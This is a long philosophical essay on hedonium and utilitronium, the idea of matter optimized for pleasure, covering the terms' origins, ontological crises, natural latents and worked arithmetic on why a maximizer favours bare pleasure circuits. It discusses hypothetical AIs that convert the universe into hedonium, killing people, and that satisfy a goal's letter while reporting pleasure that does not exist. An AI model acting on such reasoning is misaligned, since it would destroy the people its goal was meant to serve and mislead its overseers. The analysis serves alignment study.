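# Hedonium: maximizing the minimal physical basis of pleasure

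## What are hedonium and utilitronium?

Hedonium is a hypothetical kind of matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible from a given amount of resources. Nobody knows what it would look like. The idea comes from a small literature on the border of moral philosophy, decision theory and the study of advanced artificial intelligence. Writers in this literature use it to ask what follows if pleasure is what matters and someone could pursue it without limit. Utilitronium is a broader term for matter arranged to produce the most of whatever a given theory counts as ultimately valuable, whether or not that is pleasure.

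Philosophers care about hedonium mainly because valuing pleasure seems to lead to it. Suppose a person or machine values pleasant experience, learns what pleasure physically consists in, and sets out to make as much of it as possible. Human lives, which include much besides pleasure, then look like a wasteful way to do this. The efficient way seems to be to fill space with whatever arrangement of matter has the right structure and takes the fewest resources to make. It is hard to say whether a person who began by caring about happiness should welcome this result or conclude that the argument contains a mistake.

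### The ideas behind the argument

Ethical hedonism is the claim that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* distinguishes it from psychological hedonism, the claim that only pleasure and pain motivate anyone. The ethical view could be true even if the psychological one were false. An ethical hedonist can agree that a visit to the dentist was worth it because it prevented worse pain later, and still hold that the pain of the drilling was bad in itself. For a hedonist, friendship and knowledge are good only because of the enjoyment they contain or bring about.

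In this debate, "pleasure" includes contentment, relief and tranquility as well as bodily thrills and ecstasy. Philosophers disagree about what unites these states. Phenomenalists think pleasure is a certain feel, while intentionalists think it is always directed at something, such as a fine day. If the intentionalists are right, hedonium would have to be pleased about something, so it would need at least enough machinery to represent an object.

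Valence is how good or bad an experience feels. A warm bath has positive valence, a toothache has negative valence, and reading a bus timetable has a valence near zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) notes that psychologists make much the same distinction between positive and negative affect.

Hedonistic total utilitarianism is the view that we should do whatever leads to the greatest sum of pleasure minus pain, counting everyone who can feel. A town council that followed it, choosing between a brass band that a thousand people would mildly enjoy and a banquet that fifty people would love, would fund whichever would produce more pleasure in total. "Total" means that the sum also includes beings who will exist only because of the choice, so a world with twice as many equally happy inhabitants scores twice as high. Creating new beings who feel pleasure is therefore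 as good a way to raise the score as giving more pleasure to existing ones.

Adding up pleasure requires a unit, which writers on hedonium call the hedon, but it is doubtful that any such unit exists. Simon Knutsson (2017), a philosopher who replied to the essay that introduced hedonium, asks the reader to imagine a "fearon" of fear and a "pridon" of pride, and then to say which takes less energy to produce. The question has no clear meaning until someone explains what one unit of each would be, and Knutsson thinks the same may be true of pleasure and pain. One academic proposal defines the hedon as a just noticeable difference, the smallest change in pleasantness that a subject can detect. Knutsson observes that building a device to maximize these differences might seem like cheating, since it could produce a great many of them without feeling anything we would recognize as great joy. The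 objection doesn't show that pleasures cannot be added, but anyone who adds them has to justify doing so, and the argument for hedonium involves adding them on a very large scale.

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A commuter might give 10 to a train ride with a seat, 7 to standing and 0 to missing the train. Only the relative gaps between the numbers matter. Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Serious Stories* that adding a trillion to every outcome leaves the function the same. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent weights each outcome's number by its probability and picks the act with the highest total. The agent need not feel anything, and the numbers need not measure feelings, though they can. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than people, Nick Bostrom considers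 a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and so has to look for a utility function that captures it.

An agent also needs a world model, or ontology, which is an account of what exists and how it behaves. The everyday model contains friends, chairs and headaches, while a physicist's contains fields and particles. Someone who likes a warm kitchen and then learns that warmth is the motion of molecules has changed models, but usually still likes the kitchen. Someone who values pleasure can likewise ask what it is in physical terms, but there is much less agreement about the answer.

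Functionalists offer one answer, which is that an experience depends on how a system is organized and not on what it is made of. People can play chess with bottle caps on a paper board, as long as each cap moves by the right rules. If pleasure is like chess in this way, a computer could feel it. Many philosophers reject functionalism, and the definition of hedonium doesn't require it, since someone who believes that only living nerve tissue can feel would expect hedonium to be a kind of tissue. However, designs for hedonium that run on computers and skip steps depend on functionalism being true.

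### Where the words come from

The idea of a physical maximum of pleasure predates the names. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth compared the utilitarian principle of greatest happiness to the principles of maximum energy in physics. He suggested that just as particles move so as to maximize their total energy, souls might come to realize "the maximum energy of pleasure". Pablo Stafforini files Edgeworth's sentence under *Hedonium* in his online collection of quotations.

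The resemblance is limited. According to *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025), a study of the economist's early work, Edgeworth wanted to make utilitarianism an exact science with the help of evolutionary biology and psychophysics, the measurement of how sensation varies with stimulus. He sought to maximize pleasure for a given set of sentient beings, and modeled each as a mathematical function that reflected the individual's capacity for pleasure. Designers of hedonium don't treat the set of beings as fixed. They ask what could be built to turn resources into pleasure more effectively than anyone alive, which is a short step from asking which existing beings do so most effectively.

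"Utilitronium" is the modern term with the earliest dated record. On June 7, 2010, a user named PeerInfinity created a page for it on the wiki of LessWrong (2010), an online forum about rationality and AI, noting that the term was hard to find by searching but had come up in the forum's comments. The word was therefore already in use, and it is unclear who coined it. It was modeled on "computronium", matter arranged for the most computing power. According to an early version of the page, utilitronium is paperclips for a machine whose only goal is to make them, and for a classical utilitarian it would probably be computronium running minds in the highest pleasure a mind can have.

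Utilitronium need not be sentient, as the paperclip example shows. The preferences of whoever arranges the matter define its utility, and the matter itself may be inert. "Orgasmium" is an older name for hedonium. On the LessWrong wiki's discussion page, one contributor objected to treating it as a synonym for "utilitronium", because utilitronium maximizes its creator's utility whereas orgasmium is matter that experiences maximum utility. Vladimir Nesov replied on January 19, 2011 that the description of orgasmium should refer to bliss or happiness instead, since utility isn't necessarily something anyone experiences. Their exchange contains the earliest dated use of "orgasmium" that is easy to trace, though the word may well be older.

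Nesov had also rewritten the utilitronium page in July 2010, adding the qualification that no homogeneous arrangement of matter will be best for more complex values. A person who cares about friendship, discovery and music as well as pleasure would get little from a universe filled with copies of a single thing. Their utilitronium, if the word applies at all, would have to look something like a civilization.

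The term "hedonium" came last. The entry *Hedonium* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, credits it to Carl Shulman, who used it in a blog post of March 24, 2012 titled *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*. He meant computing hardware optimized to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy. He called the equivalent for pain "dolorium" and argued that the two would probably be equally efficient. Olle Häggström's 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*, quoted in Wiktionary's entry *hedonium*, instead refers to the greatest amount of pleasurable experience per unit of mass. The design that produces the most pleasure per joule may not produce the most per kilogram, but the phrase "per unit of resources" covers both measures.

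Writers don't use the two terms consistently. In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, David Pearce (2019) uses "utilitronium" for what Shulman called hedonium, namely fairly uniform matter and energy optimized for raw bliss. The "shockwave" is the front of an expanding region in which self-copying probes, spreading at close to the speed of light, would convert matter and energy into utilitronium. Pearce, a philosopher best known for proposing to abolish suffering through biotechnology, thinks classical utilitarians are committed to launching this shockwave. He had argued the same in Facebook posts from 2012 and 2013, collected in *Social Media Pre-2014*.

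LessWrong currently defines hedonium as a homogeneous substance with limited consciousness in constant supreme bliss. Shulman's definition includes neither homogeneity nor limited consciousness. It requires only the most pleasure per unit, which could in principle come from a large and intricate mind, just as a bus is bigger than a motor scooter but moves more passengers per liter of fuel. Knutsson adds that nobody knows whether the greatest sum would come from concentrating pleasure in a few very intense experiences or spreading it over many mild ones. The claim that hedonium would be simple and dimly conscious therefore needs an argument, and including it in the definition obscures that.

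### Bostrom's stripped-down minds

The best-known case for the simple version is a paragraph in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is hedonism, and which therefore wants to cover the universe with hedonium. It might first produce computronium, then use it to run digital minds in states of euphoria. To get more from its resources, it leaves out every mental faculty that pleasure does not need and takes any computational shortcut that its definition of pleasure allows.

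Bostrom suggests four ways the AI might save computation. It might simulate only the reward circuitry, the part of a brain that registers things as good, and drop memory, perception, language, planning and self-control. It might simulate what remains in less detail, leaving out the lower-level workings of neurons. It might replace frequently repeated computations with a lookup table, a stored list of answers like a memorized multiplication table. And it might have many minds share most of their underlying machinery.

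These savings rest on different assumptions. Dropping memory and language is harmless only if a pleasure can be complete without anyone remembering it or having words for it, which seems plausible for the first second of a hot shower but less so for pride in a grown child. Simulating coarsely assumes that the organization that matters is well above the level of single neurons. The lookup table is a bigger problem for functionalists than it first appears, because it preserves the answers but removes the process that used to produce them, and many functionalists think the experience lies in that process. Shared machinery makes pleasures hard to count, because if a thousand euphoric minds run on nearly all the same hardware, someone has to explain why that makes a thousand pleasures and not one.

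Bostrom doesn't say in the passage which of these shortcuts are acceptable, and he doesn't need to, because that depends on the AI's own definition of pleasure. If the definition is too loose, the AI could take all four shortcuts and produce no pleasure at all, while reporting an enormous quantity by its own measure. Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for satisfying the letter of a goal while defeating its intention. Whether this outcome would qualify depends on what the goal originally meant.

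The word returns later in the book, in a passage about a machine whose task is to do whatever is morally right. Häggström, a mathematician, quotes the passage in the blog post *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014). If the machine finds that the right act is always the one with the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, it might convert the accessible universe into hedonium. Everyone would then probably die, because simulating existing human brains is not the most efficient way to produce pleasure. The machine would be following a moral theory that many thoughtful people have held, rather than a crude goal someone had given it.

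### The argument in steps

Bostrom's hedonistic AI starts with a definition of pleasure. A fuller statement must explain how an agent goes from valuing an experience to valuing a structure. The agent can be a machine, a person or a civilization; Pearce's version concerns human utilitarians. Below, a "realizer" is a physical system that counts, in the agent's new world model, as an instance of what the agent valued in the old one.

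1. The agent values pleasant experience for its own sake, and values nothing else in that way.
2. When its world model changes, the agent translates this value into the terms of the new model, and from then on values whatever structure pleasure consists in there.
3. That structure has cheap realizers, systems that have all of it and almost nothing else that belongs to a human or animal life.
4. Value adds up. A second realizer is worth as much as the first, however many exist already and however alike they are.
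5. Therefore an agent that maximizes total value will build the cheapest realizer, meaning the one that costs least per unit of pleasure, everywhere it can reach.

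## How can a value placed on experience be carried into a new model of the world?

In step 2 of the argument, the agent translates its value into the terms of a new world model. It is hard to see how it could do this for pleasure. In the everyday model, a man enjoying a hot bath has a certain amount of pleasure, much as he has a certain height. A model made of neurons, computations or fields has no such quantity, so an agent that knows only that more pleasure is better cannot yet rank two arrangements of particles.

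In *Ontological crisis in humans* (2012), the computer engineer Wei Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its utility function refers to everyday objects such as coins, so the robot crashes when a prankster replaces its world model with one based on particle physics, in which those objects don't appear. Dai thinks people would face the same difficulty if they really adopted physics as their world model, because our values depend on treating pain as a label attached to a person, and physics contains no such labels. We avoid this difficulty by keeping the everyday model and consulting physics only when it helps. That works until someone has to decide "exactly what patterns of particle movements constitute pain or pleasure", as anyone who builds hedonium must. Dai allows that there may be no principled way to decide, since evolution put our everyday models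 together piecemeal.

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, proposes that if X turns out to consist of Y, we should by default feel about Y as we felt about X. On this view, happiness doesn't become pointless when we learn that it is neurons firing. Arbital recommends this default but doesn't claim to derive it from logic. Someone who valued a warm kitchen could, just as consistently, stop caring about warmth on learning what it is.

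The default also assumes that the agent knows what Y is. Suppose we valued warmth and had always counted both fireplaces and chili peppers as "warm". We would then learn from physics that the two are quite different, and we would have to decide whether to value one or both. The same could happen with pleasure if a bodily thrill and quiet contentment have little in common physically.

### De Blanc's translation map

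Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) introduced the phrase "ontological crisis" and offers a procedure for resolving one. De Blanc first rejects the option of defining the agent's utility function over its perceptions alone, which would avoid a crisis because the agent's possible perceptions stay the same when its model changes. His reason is that the builders of an agent care about what it does to the world, and perceptions are only a proxy for that. For example, an agent that valued other people's happiness in this way would be content with a film of smiling faces.

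His procedure applies to finite state models, in which the world is always in one of a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent's sensors give a reading. A matrix Tˣ gives the probability of each move when the agent takes action x, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old model O₀ and the new model O₁ have different states but the same possible actions and sensor readings.

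The translation map φ assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. It has to run from new to old because the agent's utility function U is defined only on old states. The agent evaluates a new state by averaging U over the old states it might translate to, weighted by their probabilities, which gives a new utility function, U∘φ. If a brain state translates to "happy" with probability 0.7 and "bored" with probability 0.3, and happy is worth 10 and bored 0, the brain state is worth 7.

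The result depends on φ, which de Blanc wants to choose by the structure of the two models and not by how their states are labeled. If the models have the same structure, φ should match them exactly, and if their structures are nearly the same, the match should be nearly exact. To define a quantity that a computer can minimize, he also uses a second map, from old states to new ones, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse.

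Bisimulation requires that each model can be used to approximately reproduce the other's forecasts. φ translates a state of the new model into the old model, the old model forecasts the effect of an action, and φ⁻¹ translates that forecast back. The result should be close to the new model's own forecast. The same should hold in the other direction, starting from a state of the old model.

Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far approximate probabilities q are from the true probabilities p. The divergence, written D(p‖q), is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all outcomes, and it is zero when the two agree. If someone forecasts heads with probability 0.9 for a fair coin, the divergence is about 0.74 bits. If the forecast gives probability zero to something that can happen, the divergence is infinite.

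De Blanc chooses φ and φ⁻¹ together so as to minimize the sum of four quantities:

| Quantity | When it is large |
|---|---|
| Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) | The old model, used by way of the translation, forecasts the new states badly |
| D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) | The old model forecasts badly what the sensors register in the new states |
| Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) | The new model forecasts the old states badly |
| D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹) | The new model forecasts badly what the sensors register in the old states |

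(His printed formula multiplies the sensor matrices by an extra map, which makes their dimensions clash, but his prose describes these four terms.)

### A corridor with one cell too many

De Blanc tries this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor, which it believes has four cells. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. Most people would say it should still go to the right end, though one could perhaps argue for the fourth cell, which it used to believe was the right end.

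The best map that his program found gives these probabilities:

| New cell | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The translated utility function gives 1 to the right end and 0 to every other cell, as intuition suggests.

The middle cell has no counterpart in the old model, and the map splits it almost evenly between old cells 2 and 3. If it translated entirely to old cell 2, a step to the left would lead to the left end in the old model but to new cell 2 in the real corridor. The forecast would give probability zero to what actually happens, and the divergence would be infinite. Translating the cell entirely to old cell 3 causes the same problem for a step to the right. With the split, the forecast gives the true outcome a probability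 of a little over a third in both directions, which is poor but keeps the divergence finite.

De Blanc remarks that the agent can translate from one model to the other and back, nearly recovering what it started with. This holds for the two ends but much less for the middle cell, which returns to itself with a probability of 0.276 and more often lands on one of its neighbors.

The split did no harm because the agent's goal was at the end of the corridor. If the agent had wanted to stand in old cell 3, new cell 4 would be worth 1 and the middle cell 0.496. The 0.496 only reflects how badly the old concept fits the new corridor, not a judgment that standing in the middle is half as good. If pleasure translated in this way, some physical systems would count as half-pleasures for the same reason, and a maximizing agent would have to consider whether building one took less than half the resources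 needed for a full pleasure.

The search is another weak point. The program used hill climbing, which starts from a random map and makes small improvements until it can find no more. It stopped at several local optima, and the published map is the best of ten runs. Two agents with the same values and the same evidence could therefore come to value different things because their searches started in different places. Anyone can check that the answer is sensible for a corridor of five cells, but nobody could do so for a brain. De Blanc says that the method is ad hoc and that the computation becomes intractable for large models.

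### What a good predictor can forget

De Blanc's method compares two particular models. It would help to know whether all good models of the same world have something in common, because a value attached to that common part would survive any change of model. Computational mechanics, a field between physics and the theory of computation, has an answer for one kind of case. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, consider an observer who watches a sequence of events and wants to forecast the rest. They group histories that give the same probabilities for every possible future, ignoring any other differences between them, and call each group a causal state.

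Take a woman who is in one of three moods each day and writes it in her diary. Her mood today gives these probabilities for tomorrow:

| Today | Cheerful tomorrow | Serene tomorrow | Glum tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Serene | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Glum | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The first two rows are identical, so anyone who wants to forecast her mood needs to remember only whether today was glum, not whether a good day was cheerful or serene. The process therefore has three moods but only two causal states. In the long run, half her days are glum and the good days divide equally between cheerful and serene, so remembering the exact mood takes 1.5 bits on average, while remembering the causal state takes 1 bit.

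Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that causal states forecast as well as the complete history does, and that no set of states that forecasts equally well stores less information. They also prove that any other set that forecasts as well and stores as little is the same set under different names, except perhaps for histories with probability zero. Two observers working independently would therefore arrive at the same states, and a value placed on one of those states would need no clever translation.

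Predictive equivalence preserves whatever helps with forecasts, but there is no general reason why everything we value should help with them. The woman in the diary example may think a serene day worth twice as much as a cheerful one, yet a model that stores only causal states won't record which kind she had unless the difference affects its predictions. Such a model would probably preserve pleasure as a whole, since pleased people behave differently from miserable ones, but it might lose finer differences between pleasures.

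### When translation is guaranteed

Besides forecasting from the past, models can explain why observations go together, using latent variables that nobody observes directly. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that human values are about latent variables in our own models. People cared about their friends and British pantomime long before anyone knew that both consist of quantum fields.

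Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when such a variable must reappear in someone else's model. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with entirely different latent variables. Alice wants to be sure that her variable Λ is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable can work out the value of hers.

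The answer depends on whether a variable is a natural latent, which means that it satisfies two conditions, mediation and redundancy. Mediation holds if X₁ and X₂ are independent of each other once we know the variable, so that it accounts for everything connecting them. Redundancy holds if we can work out the variable from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, where X₁ and X₂ are two chunks of the gas, far apart and each containing a great many molecules. We can estimate the temperature very precisely from either chunk alone, so redundancy holds. Once we know the temperature, knowing the detailed motions in one chunk gives us practically no more information about those in the other, so mediation holds too.

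By the theorem, if Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent, any variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂ determines it. If Bob's variable mediates between them, it must carry all the information they share. That includes Λ, because Λ can be read off from either X₁ or X₂ alone. Bob may know much more than the temperature, but he must know at least the temperature to explain how the two chunks are related.

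Being a natural latent is necessary for guaranteed translation as well as sufficient. X₁ is trivially a mediator, because once we know X₁, X₂ adds no information about it. Bob might therefore use X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable. If Alice wants a guarantee that holds whichever Bob uses, her variable must be readable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Real variables rarely meet such conditions exactly, but the theorem still holds approximately when they are nearly met. Wentworth and Lorell describe a woman who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats the process with the same coin. The two results nearly always match, and knowing the second leaves, on average, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12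 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often.

If pleasure were a natural latent, step 2 of the argument for hedonium would be well supported, at least for people. Someone could compute pleasure from the variables of any neuroscience that fully explained why the signs of pleasure go together. The translator would not need to settle beforehand what pleasure is.

### Does pleasure qualify?

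The obvious observations to try are what people report, what they choose, what their faces show and what happens in their brains. These agree fairly well for the simplest pleasures. A thirsty hiker who drinks cold water alone will reach for more, look relieved and later describe the drink as wonderful, and a brain scan would presumably show something distinctive. If every case were like this, pleasure might come close to being a natural latent.

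A dinner guest who dislikes the soup is a harder case. He smiles, calls it delicious and accepts a second bowl. Redundancy fails because neither his words nor his face nor his choice shows how little he enjoys it. Mediation also fails because even if we knew how much pleasure each guest felt, their smiles and compliments would still be correlated, since politeness produces both. A variable that included both pleasure and politeness would mediate better, but it would be harder to infer from each sign alone. For example, a scan of the guest's reward circuitry might show how he feels about the soup but not that he is being polite.

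Wentworth and Lorell have a technique that helps with noise. We learn little about a die's bias from one roll, so they treat the first 500 rolls as one observation and the next 500 as the other. We could likewise watch the guest through the first half of the meal and then through the second. Each half would provide many signs, so accidents such as a passing itch would average out, but the effect of politeness would remain because the guest is polite throughout.

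A looser form of redundancy might be enough. Nobody could read pleasure exactly from any one sign, but each sign would carry all the information about it that the signs together contain. David Lorell's *Redux* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that whenever a variable approximately meets this looser standard, some other variable approximately meets the strict one, with a total error at most 1,771 times as large. Readers soon lowered the constant to 96. With that constant, if the errors in the loose version totaled a hundredth of a bit, the error in the strict version could still be nearly a whole bit. Whether someone is pleased is a yes-or-no fact that contains at most one bit, so this bound is too weak to be useful here. Lorell expects the true constant to be between about 2 and 5, which would make the result useful.

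The signs may also share more than one thing. What a person says and what they choose may both reflect their considered judgment, while the face and the brain scan reflect something more immediate. Wentworth expects most everyday concepts to need several natural latents in combination. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (2026) describes a theory by Sam Eisenstat that allows for this. The theory gives each group of observations its own latent variable and sets out when two such models will agree. The agreement is looser than before, since Bob may need a variable together with the more general ones above it to recover Alice's. If pleasure is several things in this way, it would translate into several variables, and the agent would have to decide how much it cares about each. The mathematics does not solve this problem, which is the same one raised by the fireplace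 and the chili pepper.

### Little information, much matter

None of these papers discusses hedonium, so any conclusion about it is an inference from their results. The theorems don't show that pleasure has a tiny core that someone could build by itself. They can seem to, because causal states and natural latents both discard whatever is inessential (Wentworth and Lorell call a natural latent the minimal mediator), and hedonium is also what remains when someone discards everything inessential to pleasure.

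"Minimal" has two meanings here. In the theorems, the minimal model is the one whose states store the least information, which is also how *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) defines it. In the argument for hedonium, the minimal system is the physical one that takes the fewest resources to build. A description that stores little information can apply to a system that takes many resources to build. The temperature of a gas is a single number, whatever the volume of the gas. The score of a football match takes only a few bits to write down, but the match needs two teams and a ball, and someone who wanted as many victories as possible would gain none by writing down winning scores.

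The two kinds of size can also differ in the other direction. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment with only two hidden states. One action resets the state by a fair coin toss, the other leaves it as it is, and after each action the agent gets a noisy reading. As long as the agent leaves the state alone, the readings accumulate, and its degree of belief about which state the environment is in can take ever more values, each of which gives a different forecast. A complete predictive model of this environment therefore needs infinitely many states.

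So it might take only a few bits to specify how pleasant an experience is, and yet the smallest thing that has such an experience might be a whole brain. It might also be something much smaller. Step 3 of the argument says that the structure can be realized with few resources. That claim needs support from a theory of what pleasure is, and the mathematics of translation doesn't provide any.

### A circuit without the signs

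The hedonium that Bostrom describes might be only reward circuitry, which has no face or voice and never chooses anything. The translation theorem concerned a variable that people could read from several separate signs, and hedonium like this would have only one of them. Similarly, one molecule moving at the average speed is not a small sample of room temperature, because a gas at room temperature contains molecules moving at many speeds. The molecule doesn't contain two chunks from which anyone could read the same temperature, so the theorem's guarantee does not extend to it.

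More generally, if pleasure is a function of the variables in a complete neuroscience, the theorem fixes that function only for situations that have some probability of occurring in the world where Alice and Bob agree. Human beings have formed their idea of pleasure in a world without bare pleasure circuits, so two functions could give the same answer for every person who has ever lived and opposite answers for the circuit. Shalizi and Crutchfield note similarly, about causal states, that two equally good minimal models may classify histories of probability zero differently, since no observation will ever reveal the difference.

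Baltieri and colleagues show how easily a model can have this kind of blind spot. They connect their two-state environment to a simple controller that never leaves the state alone for more than two steps in a row. Only finitely many beliefs then arise, so a finite model can predict everything that happens. The model is small because it omits what would happen if someone left the state alone for longer. Our concept of pleasure may likewise be manageable because it omits what would happen in situations we don't encounter.

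De Blanc's criterion does give an answer about the circuit, because it requires a translation of every state in the new model, however unusual. Suppose that in the agent's old model a pleased person smiles nine times out of ten, and a piece of furniture never does. The circuit never smiles, so translating it as "pleased" adds about 3.3 bits to the sensor term, while translating it as "furniture" adds nothing. The criterion therefore favors "furniture", which a builder of hedonium wouldn't like. If the agent already had a brain scanner, and its old model linked pleasure to a certain pattern on the screen, the circuit would match that sign of pleasure but not the others, and the translation would depend on how many signs of each kind the agent's sensors happened to cover.

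This is a reason to doubt the criterion as much as the circuit. Some patients with severe brain-stem injuries are fully conscious but cannot move or speak. Such a patient may show no outward sign of pleasure when he hears a favorite song, and a translation that classed him as having no experiences would be badly wrong. We think he can enjoy the song because his brain is much like the brains of people who can tell us they enjoy music. The circuit resembles those brains in only one part, so the same reasoning would apply to it only if that part were enough for pleasure.

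## Why would maximizing the translated value produce stripped-down pleasure?

Suppose the agent has settled on a translation map φ that gives a bare pleasure circuit some chance of counting as pleased. The agent can now apply the utility function U∘φ to the world as its new model describes it. Although this function doesn't itself favor small or simple things, an agent that maximizes it will tend to favor them, because φ gives many different physical systems the same value and some of those systems require far fewer resources than others.

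For example, the old model might have a state called "pleased", worth 3. The new states that φ maps to it might include a woman laughing with her sister, a computer program that reproduces everything her brain does, and a piece of reward circuitry running by itself. U distinguishes only between old states, so U∘φ gives all three a value of 3. An agent that could have just one of them, without using any resources, might as well pick at random. An agent with limited resources has a reason to choose, because the same resources produce more of some than of others. Similarly, a shopper who wants as many calories as possible for ten dollars will buy cooking oil, even with nothing against vegetables, because vegetables cost more per calorie.

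### Spending a thousand watts

Suppose the agent has 1,000 watts and can power three kinds of things. A whole person needs 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses, and feels pleasure worth 3 each second. An emulated mind, a program that reproduces everything a brain does, feels the same pleasure on 2 watts. A bare circuit needs only 0.01 watts, but the agent gives it a 0.6 probability of feeling the same pleasure and a 0.4 probability of feeling nothing. All these numbers are illustrative except the brain's power use.

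| Option | Power for one | Expected value of one, per second | Number the budget can run | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole person | 20 W | 3 | 50 | 150 |
| Emulated mind | 2 W | 3 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Bare circuit | 0.01 W | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 | 100,000 | 180,000 |

One circuit has a lower expected value than one person, but the agent can run so many circuits that they produce far more expected value for the same power. A watt adds 0.15 to the total if it goes to people, 1.5 if it goes to emulated minds and 180 if it goes to circuits. Moving a watt from people or emulated minds to circuits always raises the total, and the gain doesn't shrink as more watts are moved, so the agent puts all its power into circuits rather than building a mixture.

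The agent's doubt about whether circuits can feel makes almost no difference to its choice. Circuits have a higher expected total than people if the chance that they feel is above one in 2,000, and a higher one than emulated minds if it is above one in 200. Suppose an agent must choose between circuits and people and thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that circuits feel anything. The expected total is 300 for circuits and 150 for people, so it builds circuits. If circuits of this design can't feel, none of the 100,000 does, so the agent has accepted a 99.9 percent chance of producing no pleasure at all.

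The agent should probably also trust its favorite design less than it does. If it searches millions of designs for pleasure that takes few resources, some will take few resources because they feel nothing, and φ will misclassify a few of these. Those few will appear the most efficient, so the winning design is more likely to be a mistake than a design picked at random. An agent that understands this will lower its probability that the winner feels pleasure, but it would have to lower it by a factor of 120, from 0.6 to 0.005, before emulated minds became as good a choice.

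The same arithmetic applies to the parts of a mind. Suppose that memory makes an emulated mind's pleasures richer, and that removing it would reduce their value from 3 to 2.7 and the power needed from 2 watts to 1.6. The same power budget would then run 625 minds instead of 500, and the total value would rise from 1,500 to about 1,690. An efficient designer would therefore remove memory, even though it added to each mind's pleasure, and would keep a part only if it increased the value of the pleasure by a larger proportion than it increased the power needed. Bostrom's AI left out the faculties that pleasure doesn't need. This designer would also leave out some that improve it, and might end up with a great many rather dull pleasures.

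### Which assumptions do the work?

The example assumes that value adds up, so that the last circuit is worth as much as the first. Suppose instead that the value of each kind of thing grows with the square root of its number, so that four people are worth only twice as much as one. If the agent runs n things of one kind, each worth v on its own and using c watts, their combined value is v√n. An extra watt for that kind adds about v/(2c√n). The agent maximizes total value when an extra watt would add the same amount for every kind, which happens when it allocates power to each kind in proportion to v²/c.

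| Option | v²/c | Share of spending | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole people | 0.45 | 0.1% | 1.4 W |
| Emulated minds | 4.5 | 1.4% | 13.7 W |
| Bare circuits | 324 | 98.5% | 985 W |

The agent now wants some of everything, but circuits still get nearly all the power. The people's share is too small to run even one person, which takes 20 watts. It would reach that level only if the whole budget were about 14,600 watts.

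This rule also rewards the agent for inventing new kinds. If it could make 100 slightly different kinds of circuit and each counted separately, people and emulated minds together would get only about 0.015 percent of the power. An agent that values variety would therefore need a way to decide which differences between pleasures matter.

Value might instead level off as total pleasure of any kind increases. If the agent were certain that circuits feel pleasure, this wouldn't change its choice, because the largest total would still have the most value. If it is uncertain, it has a reason to run some minds that definitely feel, in case circuits don't. When value grows with the square root of total pleasure, the agent uses about 0.2 percent of its power on emulated minds, which is enough for one of them. When value grows with the logarithm, so that every doubling of total pleasure adds the same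 value, it uses about 40 percent, which is also the probability that circuits feel nothing. An uncertain agent can therefore have reason to keep larger minds, provided that value levels off quickly enough. It still has no reason to keep people, because emulated minds provide the same safeguard for a tenth of the power.

A second assumption is that the agent doesn't care which realizer it gets. To prefer one, it would have to add a distinction that its old values didn't contain. For instance, on learning that pleasure can exist without a person, it might decide that it cares more about pleasure that belongs to someone. A mild preference wouldn't change what it builds. Twenty watts' worth of circuits has an expected value of 3,600, so the agent would build people only if it valued a person's pleasure at more than 3,600 instead of 3. It could also refuse to give up a person for any number of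 circuits.

The third assumption is that small systems can realize pleasure using little power. If the circuit needed more than 1.2 watts, the agent would build emulated minds, and if it needed more than 12 watts, even people would produce more pleasure per watt than circuits. Maximization favors efficiency, and efficient things may be large. Suppose an emulated mind's pleasure tripled each time its power supply doubled. With 1,000 watts, circuits would still produce more pleasure. With more than about 7,200 watts, the agent would do better to put all its power into one enormous mind, which would be very unlike the reward circuits that Bostrom describes.

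Finally, the example assumes that φ assigns a value to bare circuits, which the old model never had to classify. A cautious agent might refuse to extend φ that far and build only things it was sure could feel pleasure. But that amounts to giving circuits a value of zero, which is a stronger judgment than it seems. Someone with no idea whether a circuit could feel pleasure would hardly put the probability below one in 200, and any higher probability is enough to favor circuits over emulated minds. If value is linear, then, doubt won't make an agent leave unfamiliar things alone, so an agent that is supposed to do so needs a separate rule.

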